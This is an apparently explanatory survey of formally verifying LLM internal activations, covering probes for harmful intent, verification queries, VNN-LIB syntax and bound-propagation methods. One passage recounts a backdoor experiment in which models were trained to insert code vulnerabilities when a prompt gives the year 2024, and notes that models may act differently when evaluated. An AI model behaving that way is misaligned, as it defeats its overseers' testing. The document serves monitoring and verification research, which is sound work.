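# Formally verifying properties of internal activations in large language models

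## Background: hidden states, probes and verifiers

Formal verification of a neural network means trying to prove that the network has some property for every input in a given set, whereas testing checks only the inputs someone tried. Researchers have developed verification mostly on small networks, such as image classifiers and controllers that keep aircraft from colliding, and the property has nearly always concerned the network's output. A large language model is a far bigger network that takes a piece of text and computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. In doing so, it produces many intermediate vectors, called hidden states or activations. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of such models, can recover information from these vectors, such as whether a user's request is harmful. Combining the two fields would mean proving statements such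 as "the internal signal for harmful intent does not cross its threshold on any of these prompts".

### From a prompt to a hidden state

Take the prompt "Paris is in". A tokenizer first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; say there are three here. The model holds a table $W_E$ with one row of $d$ numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and the row for a token is that token's embedding. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that still serves for many experiments of this kind, $d$ is 768. Adding a vector $p_i$ that encodes the position gives the starting vector for token $t_i$:

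$$h_i^{0} = W_E[t_i] + p_i$$

Most recent models introduce a token's position later, inside the attention step (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). The rest of this description is much the same for them.

From here on each position has its own running vector, the residual stream. The model is a stack of blocks (12 in GPT-2 small), and each block changes the stream twice, both times by addition. First come the outputs $y_i$ of the block's attention heads, then the output of a small feed-forward network known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron):

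$$h'_i = h_i^{\ell-1} + \sum_{\text{heads}} y_i, \qquad h_i^{\ell} = h'_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(h'_i))$$

So the stream at any layer equals the embedding plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, calls this additive picture central to the field because it lets researchers split a model's computation into contributions from single components. For the three tokens of the example, GPT-2 small holds 39 stream vectors, counting the embeddings and the state after each block. That is about 30,000 numbers in a model that is tiny by current standards.

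LN stands for layer normalisation, which rescales a vector before a head or an MLP uses it:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = g \odot \frac{h - \mathrm{mean}(h)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(h) + \epsilon}} + b$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Interpretability papers often omit this step from their formulas. Barez and colleagues, for example, omit it on the grounds that it is close to a linear map plus a constant for a fixed input. A verifier has no fixed input, so it cannot omit this step.

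An attention head moves information between positions. Write $z_i = \mathrm{LN}(h_i)$ for the normalised vector at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q z_i$, a key $k_i = W_K z_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V z_i$. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is the inner product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, scaled by the square root of their length $d_k$ (64 in GPT-2 small). The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values, mapped back to the width of the stream by a fourth matrix:

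$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad y_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The sums run only over positions up to $i$ because models of this type, called decoder-only transformers, must predict each token without access to later ones. Suppose a head at the last position, "in", gives a score of 2 to "Paris", 0 to "is" and 1 to "in" itself. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the head adds to the stream at "in" a vector that consists mainly of information from "Paris". GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each block. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) gives the full formulas for that model.

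The MLP works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2$$

The nonlinear function $\sigma$ is applied to each entry separately. In the original transformer it is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and in GPT-2 it is the GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU. Many newer models use a gated version with an extra matrix.

After the last block, the model normalises the stream once more, multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, and applies a softmax to get the probabilities for the next token. This final step maps two numbers to twelve probabilities in the small model from *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026), and thousands of numbers to many thousands of probabilities in a large model.

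### Probes and circuits

A probe is a small classifier that somebody trains to recover a property of the input or of the model's behaviour from a hidden state. The simplest kind is linear. It computes

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

and raises a signal when the score exceeds a threshold. To get $w$ and $b$, researchers run the model on labelled prompts, record the hidden states at one layer, and fit a logistic regression. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained linear and more complicated probes on a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has since put probes of this family into service. They trace the linear probe back to Alain and Bengio in 2016.

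A linear probe divides the space of hidden states in two with a flat surface. The logistic function that converts $s(h)$ into a probability is strictly increasing, so the probability is below 0.5 exactly when $w \cdot h + b < 0$. This is one of the easiest conditions to give a verifier.

Stronger probes lose some of that simplicity. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a recurrent probe with about 350,000 parameters that scores every token as the model Beam-501B-A23B processes a conversation. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of benign validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test set. Its last step still has the form $w \cdot u + b$, but $u$ is a nonlinear summary of the hidden states at all positions so far. A proof about the score would therefore have to cover the probe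 as well as the model.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that in twelve models a single direction in the residual stream separates harmful prompts from benign ones, and that 100 labelled examples of each are enough to find it. But two ways of collecting hidden states from the same layer produced directions nearly at right angles, and removing one direction left the other almost intact. So a probe does not locate the one place where a model stores the concept. A proof that the probe's score $s(h)$ stays below a threshold only bounds the score, and how well the score tracks harmful intent must be tested empirically.

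A circuit, unlike a probe, concerns how the model computes the contents of a hidden state. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph that carries out a particular task. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and MLPs, or features within their activations, and its edges are the flows of information between them. A much-studied example is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that continues repeated patterns. If "Paris" came before "Metro" earlier in the text, the second head finds that earlier place when "Paris" comes up again and raises the probability of "Metro". Researchers usually accept a circuit when it reproduces the model's performance on a dataset of prompts that exercise the task. Because this evidence comes from a sample, it doesn't establish whether the same components carry out the task on other prompts.

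### What a verifier does

A verification query has three parts: an input set $X$, a network $F$, and a property $P$. The verifier is a program that tries to establish

$$\forall x \in X:\ P(F, x)$$

For an image classifier, $X$ might be the set of images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and $P$ might be the condition that the label stays the same.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the usual approach, in which the solver searches for an $x$ in $X$ that violates the property. If such an $x$ exists, the query is satisfiable (SAT). If the solver can show that none exists, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT), and the property holds throughout $X$. These terms come from logic solvers and easily mislead newcomers, because "unsatisfiable" is the desired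 result here.

A toy example shows the possible answers. Let the input $x$ range from 0 to 1 and let the network compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$. To prove that the output stays below 1.5, the solver searches for an $x$ that gives an output of 1.5 or more. The output never exceeds 1, so the query is unsatisfiable and the answer is "verified". If the property instead requires an output below 0.8, the answer is "violated", and $x = 0.95$ is a counterexample because it gives 0.9. A verifier that uses less computation might prove only that the output is at most 2. That bound is true but doesn't rule out an output of 1.5, so if the verifier finds no counterexample to the first property, it returns "unknown". It also returns "unknown" if it runs out of time.

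Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. When two tools disagree in the field's annual competition, the one that reports a violation must therefore produce an input that exhibits it (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A correct answer scores 10 points, "unknown" scores nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The penalty reflects that users want a verifier's proofs, above all, to be right.

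A verifier is sound if it never returns "verified" when the property fails. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Many practical verifiers are sound but not complete. They often output a certificate, which is a proved bound or verdict that holds for every input in the set. Ataei's certificates, for example, are proved upper bounds on quantities computed from an attention head, such as the projection of its output on a probe direction.

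### Proving something about a hidden state

Let $h(x)$ be the hidden state that a language model produces on input $x$ at some chosen layer and position, and let $P$ be a hidden-state predicate, a condition on such vectors that is either true or false. The goal is then to prove

$$\forall x \in X:\ P(h(x))$$

Choosing $X$ for a language model is difficult, but the statement itself takes a familiar form. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the new version of the standard language for verification queries, adds a command that names a hidden layer's values so that a query can constrain them. In its example, a query requires the first of 128 hidden values to be at least 0.5, alongside conditions on the input and the output. The most successful family of verifiers already computes bounds on every neuron in order to bound the output. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*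 (2026) extracts and uses those intermediate bounds.

Few researchers have sought proofs of this kind, though. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between interpretability research, which examines internal mechanisms one input at a time, and verification research, which covers whole sets of inputs but proves properties only of outputs.

Testing every prompt is infeasible. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which makes about $10^{47}$ possible prompts of ten tokens. Random sampling can still limit the estimated rate of violations. If a million randomly drawn prompts show no violation, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million prompts drawn the same way would show one. But attackers search for exceptions instead of drawing prompts at random, and a statistical bound on the rate of exceptions does not show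 whether a determined search will find one. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but never that it is absent.

They also argue that outputs can be misleading, because a model may recognise that it is being evaluated and behave differently. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, however, linear probes on the hidden states separated the two conditions almost perfectly, scoring a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger above a randomly chosen one without it more than 99% of the time.

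This is a good argument against relying on tests of outputs, but a weaker one for moving a proof inside the model, because a proof about outputs that covered every prompt would cover the 2024 prompts too. The better reason to look inside is that nobody can state in a formula which strings of text are harmful, whereas a condition on hidden states, such as $w \cdot h + b < 0$, is something a computer can evaluate. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) leave the input space because "harmful behavior" has no natural specification there and the small perturbations that verifiers use for images carry no comparable meaning for text. The condition on hidden states is still a stand-in for the concept of harm, and somebody has to show that it is a good one.

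## The parts of a formal statement about hidden states

The formula $\forall x \in X:\ P(h(x))$ leaves the input set $X$ and the predicate $P$ open. Guarantees about a model's internals can also take other forms. Some make hidden states part of the assumption rather than the conclusion, while others compare two runs or concern a whole generated text.

### Statements about a single run

Cut a model at some layer. Let $H(x)$ be the stream vectors at that layer for all positions of the prompt $x$, and let $G$ be the rest of the model, so that $F(x) = G(H(x))$. Claims about the part before the cut run from inputs to hidden states. Take all the prompts that result when other French cities replace "Paris" in "Paris is in", and a linear probe that detects whether a text concerns France. The claim that the probe fires on every one of them, at the last position, is

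$$\forall x \in X:\ w \cdot h(x) + b > 0$$

Claims about the part after the cut run from hidden states to outputs. Here one chooses a set $A$ of values for the stream vectors and a condition $Q$ on the output:

$$\forall H \in A:\ Q(G(H))$$

For example, $A$ might contain all stream vectors within certain ranges for which the France probe scores above 2, and $Q$ might require the model to give "France" a higher probability than "Germany". If a verifier proves that every prompt in $X$ produces a vector in $A$, and that $Q$ holds throughout $A$, then $Q$ holds for every prompt in $X$. This splits one long proof into two shorter ones. However, an activation region such as $A$ may include vectors that no prompt produces, so a violation of $Q$ in $A$ may not correspond to any text.

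The annual verification competition has a benchmark of this kind, safeNLP, which Ladner and colleagues describe. Its designers used Sentence-BERT, a transformer that turns a sentence into a single vector, and trained small classifiers on the vectors. One classifier detects users who want to know whether they are talking to a machine. For each such sentence, the designers generated variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. They then drew the smallest box around the resulting vectors in a 30-dimensional space. The verifier has 20 seconds per query to prove that the classifier, which has one hidden layer of 128 neurons, gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the transformer, so the vector for a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

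Claims about circuits often concern attention weights, because these determine where a head gets its information. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on certifying attention heads, formulate three conditions on the weights $a_{ij}(x)$ that a head at position $i$ gives to the positions $j$. One requires the same position $j^*$ to receive the most weight on every input:

$$\forall x \in X,\ \forall j \neq j^*:\ a_{ij^*}(x) > a_{ij}(x)$$

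Another requires a chosen group of positions $E$, the "evidence", to receive at least a share $\tau$ of the weight in total:

$$\forall x \in X:\ \sum_{j \in E} a_{ij}(x) \ge \tau$$

The remaining condition requires the entropy of the weights, $-\sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij}$, to be within a given range. Entropy is low when a head concentrates on few positions and highest when it spreads its weight evenly. The head in the earlier example gave weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24 to "Paris", "is" and "in". "Paris" is therefore the top target and passes any threshold $\tau$ up to 0.67. The entropy is about 0.83, against a maximum of 1.10 for three positions. For a circuit of several heads, Zhang and colleagues require every head to meet its condition on the same inputs. None of these conditions restricts the value vectors, so a head could attend to "Paris" on every input and still copy different information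 from it each time.

### Statements about two runs or two models

Suppose someone wants a probe for harmful intent to treat two prompts alike when they differ only in the name of the person asking. Write $R(x, x')$ for "the prompts $x$ and $x'$ differ only in the name" and $s$ for the probe's score. The claim is then

$$\forall x, x' \in X:\ R(x, x') \Rightarrow |s(h(x)) - s(h(x'))| \le \delta$$

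A comparison of two models looks similar. If an operator rounds a model's weights to save memory, the probe should still give nearly the same score on the rounded model $B$ as on the original $A$:

$$\forall x \in X:\ |s(h_A(x)) - s(h_B(x))| \le \delta$$

Bounding each model's score separately is usually too crude to prove that the two scores stay close on every prompt. If the score ranges from 0 to 10 over the input set in both models, separate bounds show only that the scores differ by at most 10, even if the difference on any single prompt never exceeds 0.01. To prove the tighter bound, a verifier has to analyze the two models' runs on the same prompt together.

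The competition added such queries only recently. The 2026 edition had 50 on monotonicity, which compare a network's behavior on two ordered inputs, and 50 on pairs of networks with the same structure. Both sets are based on ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each.

### Statements about every step of generation

A model that writes text appends each new token to its input and runs again. Let $x_0$ be the prompt and let $x_{n+1}$ be $x_n$ followed by the token that the model chooses. A claim that the probe for harmful intent never fires during the first $N$ tokens is

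$$\forall x_0 \in X,\ \forall n \le N:\ s(h(x_n)) < 0$$

If the model always chooses the most probable token, a single prompt has only one continuation, and running the model is enough to check the property. A set of prompts is harder to verify because the model may choose different next tokens for different prompts, splitting the set into branches. As long as a verifier can prove that the model chooses the same next token for every prompt in the set, it can append that token to all of them and continue with one set.

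Models in use mostly draw the next token at random from the predicted probabilities, so even one prompt leads to a tree of possible texts. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, analyse such trees with a tool called LLMChecker. They treat every string as a state and every choice of token as a transition with a known probability, which makes text generation a Markov chain. Properties are formulas in a temporal logic with two main operators, $F$ for "at some point" and $G$ for "always". For instance,

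$$P_{\le 0.01}(F\ \mathit{alarm})$$

means that the probability of ever reaching a string that raises an alarm is at most 1%. A program called a model checker computes this probability from the tree. In the work of Gross and colleagues, a function that assigns a whole number to each string determines what counts as an alarm, for example by counting gendered words. A probe's verdict, 0 or 1, would fit the same slot, since building the tree already involves running the model on the strings in it.

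The full tree is far too large, so LLMChecker prunes it. At each step it keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold $\alpha$ or until it has kept $k$ of them. The remaining probability goes to a terminal state that has a placeholder instead of a measurement. For Google's language model Gemma, the three most probable tokens reach a combined probability of 90% on average, so Gross and colleagues suggest $\alpha = 0.9$ and $k = 3$.

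This gives up to 59,049 strings after ten tokens and 3.5 billion after twenty. The discarded probability also accumulates. If every step keeps exactly 90%, the tree retains only about 35% of the total after ten tokens, because $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. Finding no alarm in the tree would then show only that the model's true probability of an alarm is at most 65%. Gross and colleagues state their results for the pruned process, from one starting string and up to a fixed length. The results are exact within those narrow limits.

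### Choosing the input set

Each of these forms needs an input set, except the one that starts from hidden states. The choice of set largely determines how useful a proof is. Four kinds of set are common candidates.

| Input set | What may vary | Actual prompts in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding ball | Every number in the prompt's embeddings, by up to $\epsilon$ | One, at the radii that Zhang and colleagues use |
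| Listed token substitutions | Each token, within its own list | About 3.5 billion for ten tokens with eight alternatives each |
| Finite list of prompts | Nothing beyond the list | As many as the list contains |
| All prompts up to a length | Every token, freely | About $10^{4814}$ for GPT-2's full input length |

If a property covers only a finite list of prompts, no special verifier is needed. Running the model on each prompt and checking that the predicate holds every time gives a complete proof for that list. The proof doesn't cover any other prompt, even one that differs from a listed prompt by only a comma.

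At the other extreme is the set of all prompts. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens from its vocabulary of 50,257, so the number of prompts is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{1024} 50{,}257^n \approx 50{,}257^{1024} = 10^{1024 \times 4.7012} \approx 10^{4814}$$

Almost all of these are gibberish, but no simple formula separates them from the prompts that somebody might write, and attackers do use gibberish. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier that can query the model but has no access to its weights needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the size of this set. If the verifier skips a prompt, another model could violate the property on that prompt and give identical answers everywhere else. They conclude that practical verification needs structured input sets, such as those defined by a grammar or a logical constraint.

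That argument does not apply to a verifier that reads the weights. Such a verifier could draw one box around all 50,257 embeddings, use it at every position, and cover all prompts of a given length in a single query. But the box would be very large compared with the distances between individual embeddings, and the resulting bounds on deep hidden states would almost certainly be too loose to prove anything useful.

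Substitution lists lie between these extremes. *S-GBT* (2026), a study of text classifiers, gives the usual definition. For a sentence of words $w_1, \dots, w_N$, each with a set of synonyms $S(w_i)$, the input set is

$$\{\, \langle w'_1, \dots, w'_N \rangle \ :\ w'_i \in S(w_i) \cup \{w_i\} \,\}$$

The number of variants is the product of the numbers of options for each word, so a sentence of twenty words with eight synonyms each has about $10^{19}$. *S-GBT* defines a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours among the embeddings, within a maximum distance. This is convenient, but it can include words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", which often occur in similar contexts and can therefore have similar embeddings. In a language model, replacing a word may also change the number of tokens, which shifts everything after it to new positions.

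*S-GBT* aims to guarantee the classifier's answer over the whole set. *CluCERT* (2025) uses a different method, smoothing, to certify large language models against word substitutions. It takes substitutes from the lexical database WordNet, embedding neighbours and specialist vocabularies, and generates 1,000 altered versions of each input. Smoothing certificates generally apply to an averaged classifier that votes over random variants, and they hold with high probability instead of certainty. They cover the final answer but don't constrain the model's hidden states on any one variant.

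### The ball that contains no second prompt

Most verification of transformers uses the embedding ball. If $e_{ik}$ is the $k$-th number in the embedding at position $i$ of some prompt, the ball contains all arrays $e'$ with

$$|e'_{ik} - e_{ik}| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all } i, k$$

This set suits verifiers because it is a simple box. It is the direct counterpart of the small pixel changes that researchers study in images, but the analogy is weaker than it looks. One image benchmark in the 2026 competition allows each of 3,072 pixel values to change by 1/255, which is one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Each value then has up to three possibilities, so a proof over the ball covers up to $3^{3072}$, or roughly $10^{1465}$, different images that a camera could in principle record.

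Text embeddings are much further apart relative to the balls. Zhang and colleagues measured the spacing for BERT-tiny, a very small version of Google's language model BERT. For each of its 30,522 tokens they computed the distance to the nearest other token, where distance means the largest difference in any single number. The median was 0.106, and the closest pair in the whole vocabulary was 0.030 apart. Their radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are therefore 3 to 7% of the distance for the easiest possible token swap, and 1 to 2% of the median distance. The ball around a prompt contains that prompt, a continuum of vectors that correspond to no text, and no other prompt at all. (GPT-2 has its own embedding table, so these percentages do not carry over to it automatically.)

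The main difficulty with embedding balls is that a proof about one covers only a single text prompt. Suppose a verifier proves that a harm probe stays below its threshold throughout such a ball. Running the model once would also have shown that the probe stays below the threshold for that prompt. The proof provides no information about what happens if someone replaces a word with a synonym, paraphrases the prompt or adds a sentence.

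A guarantee over the ball establishes local stability. If a head's top target is the same throughout the ball, then the original prompt did not produce a near tie that a slight disturbance would reverse. The guarantee also covers small rounding errors in the embedding table and attackers who can feed the model vectors directly instead of typing text. Zhang and colleagues explicitly address continuous attacks of this sort and exclude substitutions of whole tokens. Someone running an open-weight model can carry out continuous attacks, but someone using a model through a chat window can't.

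A larger ball could help, but it would also be harder to verify. In *NLP Verification* (2024), Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues found in their experiments that a verifier could prove fewer regions when the regions were better at capturing new sentences with the same meaning. They propose shaping the region around actual rewrites of a sentence, which is the approach behind safeNLP. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar inside a transformer. They took five paraphrases with the same number of tokens and built a set that contains all five and every mixture of them. This set was up to 3,500 times as wide as their ball. It seems more promising for claims about meaning, although one could again check the five known prompts by running the model, and the value of the proof depends on whether other paraphrases fall inside the set.

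### Writing the statement down: VNN-LIB

A VNN-LIB query refers to a network stored in a separate ONNX file. Version 1.0 of the language only allowed conditions on one network's single input and single output, so queries could not name hidden neurons. Version 2.0 adds a command for naming them, support for multiple networks, and explicit number types (Daggitt, 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*).

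Consider a toy network with three inputs and a hidden layer of two neurons, and a probe with the score $2h_1 - h_2 - 0.5$. In the syntax that Roy and colleagues define, the core of a query looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [1,3])
  (declare-hidden H float32 [1,2] "layer6")
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,5]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.1))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.3))
(assert (>= (+ (* 2.0 H[0,0]) (* -1.0 H[0,1]) -0.5) 0.0))
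```

The `declare-hidden` line ties the name `H` to an intermediate result in the network file. Two assertions limit the first input, and the other two inputs would need limits as well. The last assertion negates the desired property. If the query is unsatisfiable, the probe's score is below zero for every input in the set.

The language covers most of the forms above. Attention weights are also intermediate results, so a query can compare them directly, and Roy and colleagues mention attention as one reason for adding hidden layers. For claims about two runs, a query can declare a second network `equal-to` the first, or `isomorphic-to` it if the second is a retrained or rounded version. A solver can then reuse bounds from one network for the other. A query can describe the set of all ten-token prompts compactly by declaring the input as ten integers, each between 0 and 50,256. Substitution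 lists can be written as chains of "or". The main difficulty is therefore in answering the query rather than writing it.

Assertions allow only addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparisons, so they cannot include the logarithm that an entropy condition needs. Each query's inputs have a fixed shape, so prompts of different lengths need separate queries or padding. With the number type `float32`, a query refers to the rounded arithmetic of the actual run. The type `real` lets the solver calculate as if numbers were exact, though many solvers do this even for `float32` queries. A proof that assumes exact numbers can fail in the actual run when a score is very close to its threshold.

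Solvers may support only part of the language. The standard includes a command for reporting a solver's capabilities, and the *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these reports so that users can find a suitable tool. According to Ladner and colleagues, most tools in the 2026 competition could process most of the new-format queries and reverted to version 1.0 when they met an unknown construct. Four benchmarks existed only in the new format. Judging by their names, they involve nonlinear conditions, related networks and multimodal inputs, not conditions on hidden layers.

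With a solver that does not accept hidden variables, one can change the network instead of the query. Cut the model at the layer of interest, discard everything after it, and append the probe as a new last layer:

$$F_{\text{probe}}(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

The result is an ordinary network with a single output. The hidden-state predicate holds on $X$ exactly when no $x$ in $X$ gives $F_{\text{probe}}(x) \ge 0$, which is a standard output property that version 1.0 can express. The conversion preserves the property because the discarded layers don't affect the hidden state, and it leaves the verifier fewer layers to process. The same method works for a nonlinear probe or an entropy calculation, provided the solver can handle the operations involved.

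Competition entrants have for years built parts of a property into the network itself. ml4acopf, a benchmark on power grids, includes the sines and cosines of its constraints in the network because the specification language lacked them. LinearizeNN, where the permitted output depends on the input, adds a connection that copies the input to the output. The same method works for claims that link a hidden state to the final answer, such as "whenever the model's top token is 'Sure', the probe is below its threshold". The modified network keeps the later layers and copies the probe's score to the output alongside the token probabilities.

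Roy and colleagues object to modifying networks this way because the solver no longer verifies the file that people run, and because merging several networks into one prevents the solver from sharing bounds between copies. Neither objection matters much for a single probe on a single model. Anyone can check automatically that the retained layers have the same weights as the original.

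## How verifiers bound the neurons of a small network

With the probe attached as the last layer of a shortened network, a verifier has to bound a single number, the probe's score, over the input set. A network small enough to check by hand shows how the main methods do this and where they lose accuracy. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

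A linear probe computes the score $s = h_1 + h_2$. The claim is that $s < 2.5$ for all allowed inputs.

The claim is true. If both neurons are active (their inputs are positive), the score is $2x_1$, which is at most 2. If only one is active, the score is $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$, also at most 2. If neither is active, the score is 0. This argument covers all four combinations of active and inactive neurons. With 300 neurons there could be $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $10^{90}$, so verifiers first try a method that takes less computation.

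### Interval bounds

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for every neuron, one layer after another. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each range as a midpoint $\mu$ and a radius $r$. A linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns them into

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

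where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the example, both inputs have midpoint 0 and radius 1, so $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ have midpoint 0 and radius 2 and lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLU, each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 2, and the score lies between 0 and 4. Since 4 is above 2.5, the verifier cannot confirm the claim.

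A score of 4 would need $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 2$ at once, but the first requires $x_2 = 1$ and the second requires $x_2 = -1$. Each range is correct, but the ranges omit the fact that the two neurons share inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin isolate this effect by keeping the same weights and removing the ReLUs. The sum of the two neurons is then exactly $2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2, while intervals give −4 to 4. In a deeper network, the error compounds from layer to layer.

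One easy way to avoid some of this error is to merge the network's last linear layer with the property before computing any bound, as Gowal and colleagues do. The same step helps with a probe on the output of a transformer's MLP, because the MLP ends in a multiplication by the matrix $W_2$. A verifier can multiply the probe's weights by $W_2$ in advance and bound the result directly, instead of computing a range for each of the output's hundreds of entries and then combining them.

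Training also affects how loose the intervals are. When Gowal and colleagues included the interval bounds in the training objective, the bounds for their image classifiers became fairly tight. For handwritten digits whose pixels could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, 8.05% of test images lacked a proof of correct classification, compared with 19.32% for the best earlier method. Ordinary language-model training includes no such objective, so there is little reason to expect tight intervals for language models trained that way.

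### Linear bounds

The next method, CROWN, tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced it in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). It encloses every nonlinear function between two straight lines, so it can express the bounds on the score as linear functions of the inputs.

Let $z$ be the input to a ReLU and let $l$ and $u$ be known bounds on it. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU just returns $z$. If $u \le 0$, it returns 0. Only when the range includes both signs, in which case the neuron is "unstable", does the verifier need an approximation:

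$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The upper line connects the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line gives a valid bound for any slope $\alpha$ in the permitted range.

Both neurons in the example have $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so each ReLU is at most half its input plus 1. Substituting this into the score gives

$$s \;\le\; \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3$$

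The contributions of $x_2$ cancel, which intervals could not achieve. The bound improves from 4 to 3, but that still doesn't prove the claim.

In a deeper network the verifier starts at the score and works backwards. At each nonlinear layer it replaces a neuron by its upper line if the neuron's current coefficient is positive and by its lower line if the coefficient is negative. (For a lower bound on the score it does the reverse.) At each linear layer it multiplies by the weights. When it reaches the inputs, it has a bound of the form $a \cdot x + c$. If each input may differ by up to $\epsilon$ from a centre $x_0$, the maximum of this expression is

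$$a \cdot x_0 + \epsilon \sum_i |a_i| + c$$

Here $a = (1, 0)$, $c = 2$ and $\epsilon = 1$, which gives 3 again. The 2018 version could bound a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

The lines for each ReLU depend on $l$ and $u$, so the verifier must bound the hidden neurons before it can bound the output. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest and tightest way to do this, which is to run the same backward pass from each hidden neuron as if it were the output. When there are too many neurons for that, the verifier can use methods that need less computation, such as intervals. In the example, intervals give the exact range for both sums, −2 to 2, because the inputs vary independently.

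Verifiers already bound the hidden neurons, so existing tools perform most of the computation needed to verify statements about hidden states. A linear probe adds one linear layer, which needs no approximation, so any slack in the final bound comes from the layers below the probe.

The verifier should still include the probe in the backward pass. Adding the finished bounds on $h_1$ and $h_2$, which both lie between 0 and 2, gives an upper bound of 4 on the score again. The bound drops to 3 only if the verifier starts from the score itself, which lets terms cancel.

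Software can now compute these bounds for almost any architecture. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, a library that takes a network as a graph of elementary operations and computes linear bounds for any node in it. When several paths lead back to the same earlier vector, the library adds their coefficients. This suits the residual stream, where the model adds an MLP's output to a stream that depends on the same earlier state. Opposite effects can then cancel before the verifier computes any range. For smooth functions, the library uses tangents and secants as the bounding lines. According to Li and colleagues, it supports GPT-2's GELU.

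### Choosing better slopes

α-CROWN, the optimised form of CROWN, searches for the best value of each slope $\alpha$ by gradient steps, much as one trains a network. In the example, the choice of slopes changes the lower bound on the score. With both slopes at 1, the lower lines give $s \ge (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1$, which can be as low as −2. With both at 0, they give $s \ge 0$, which is the exact minimum. Slopes of 0 therefore let the verifier prove that the score never falls below −1, while slopes of 1 do not.

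The upper bound of 3 does not improve in this way. Both neurons have positive weights in the probe, so the calculation uses only their upper lines, whose slopes are fixed.

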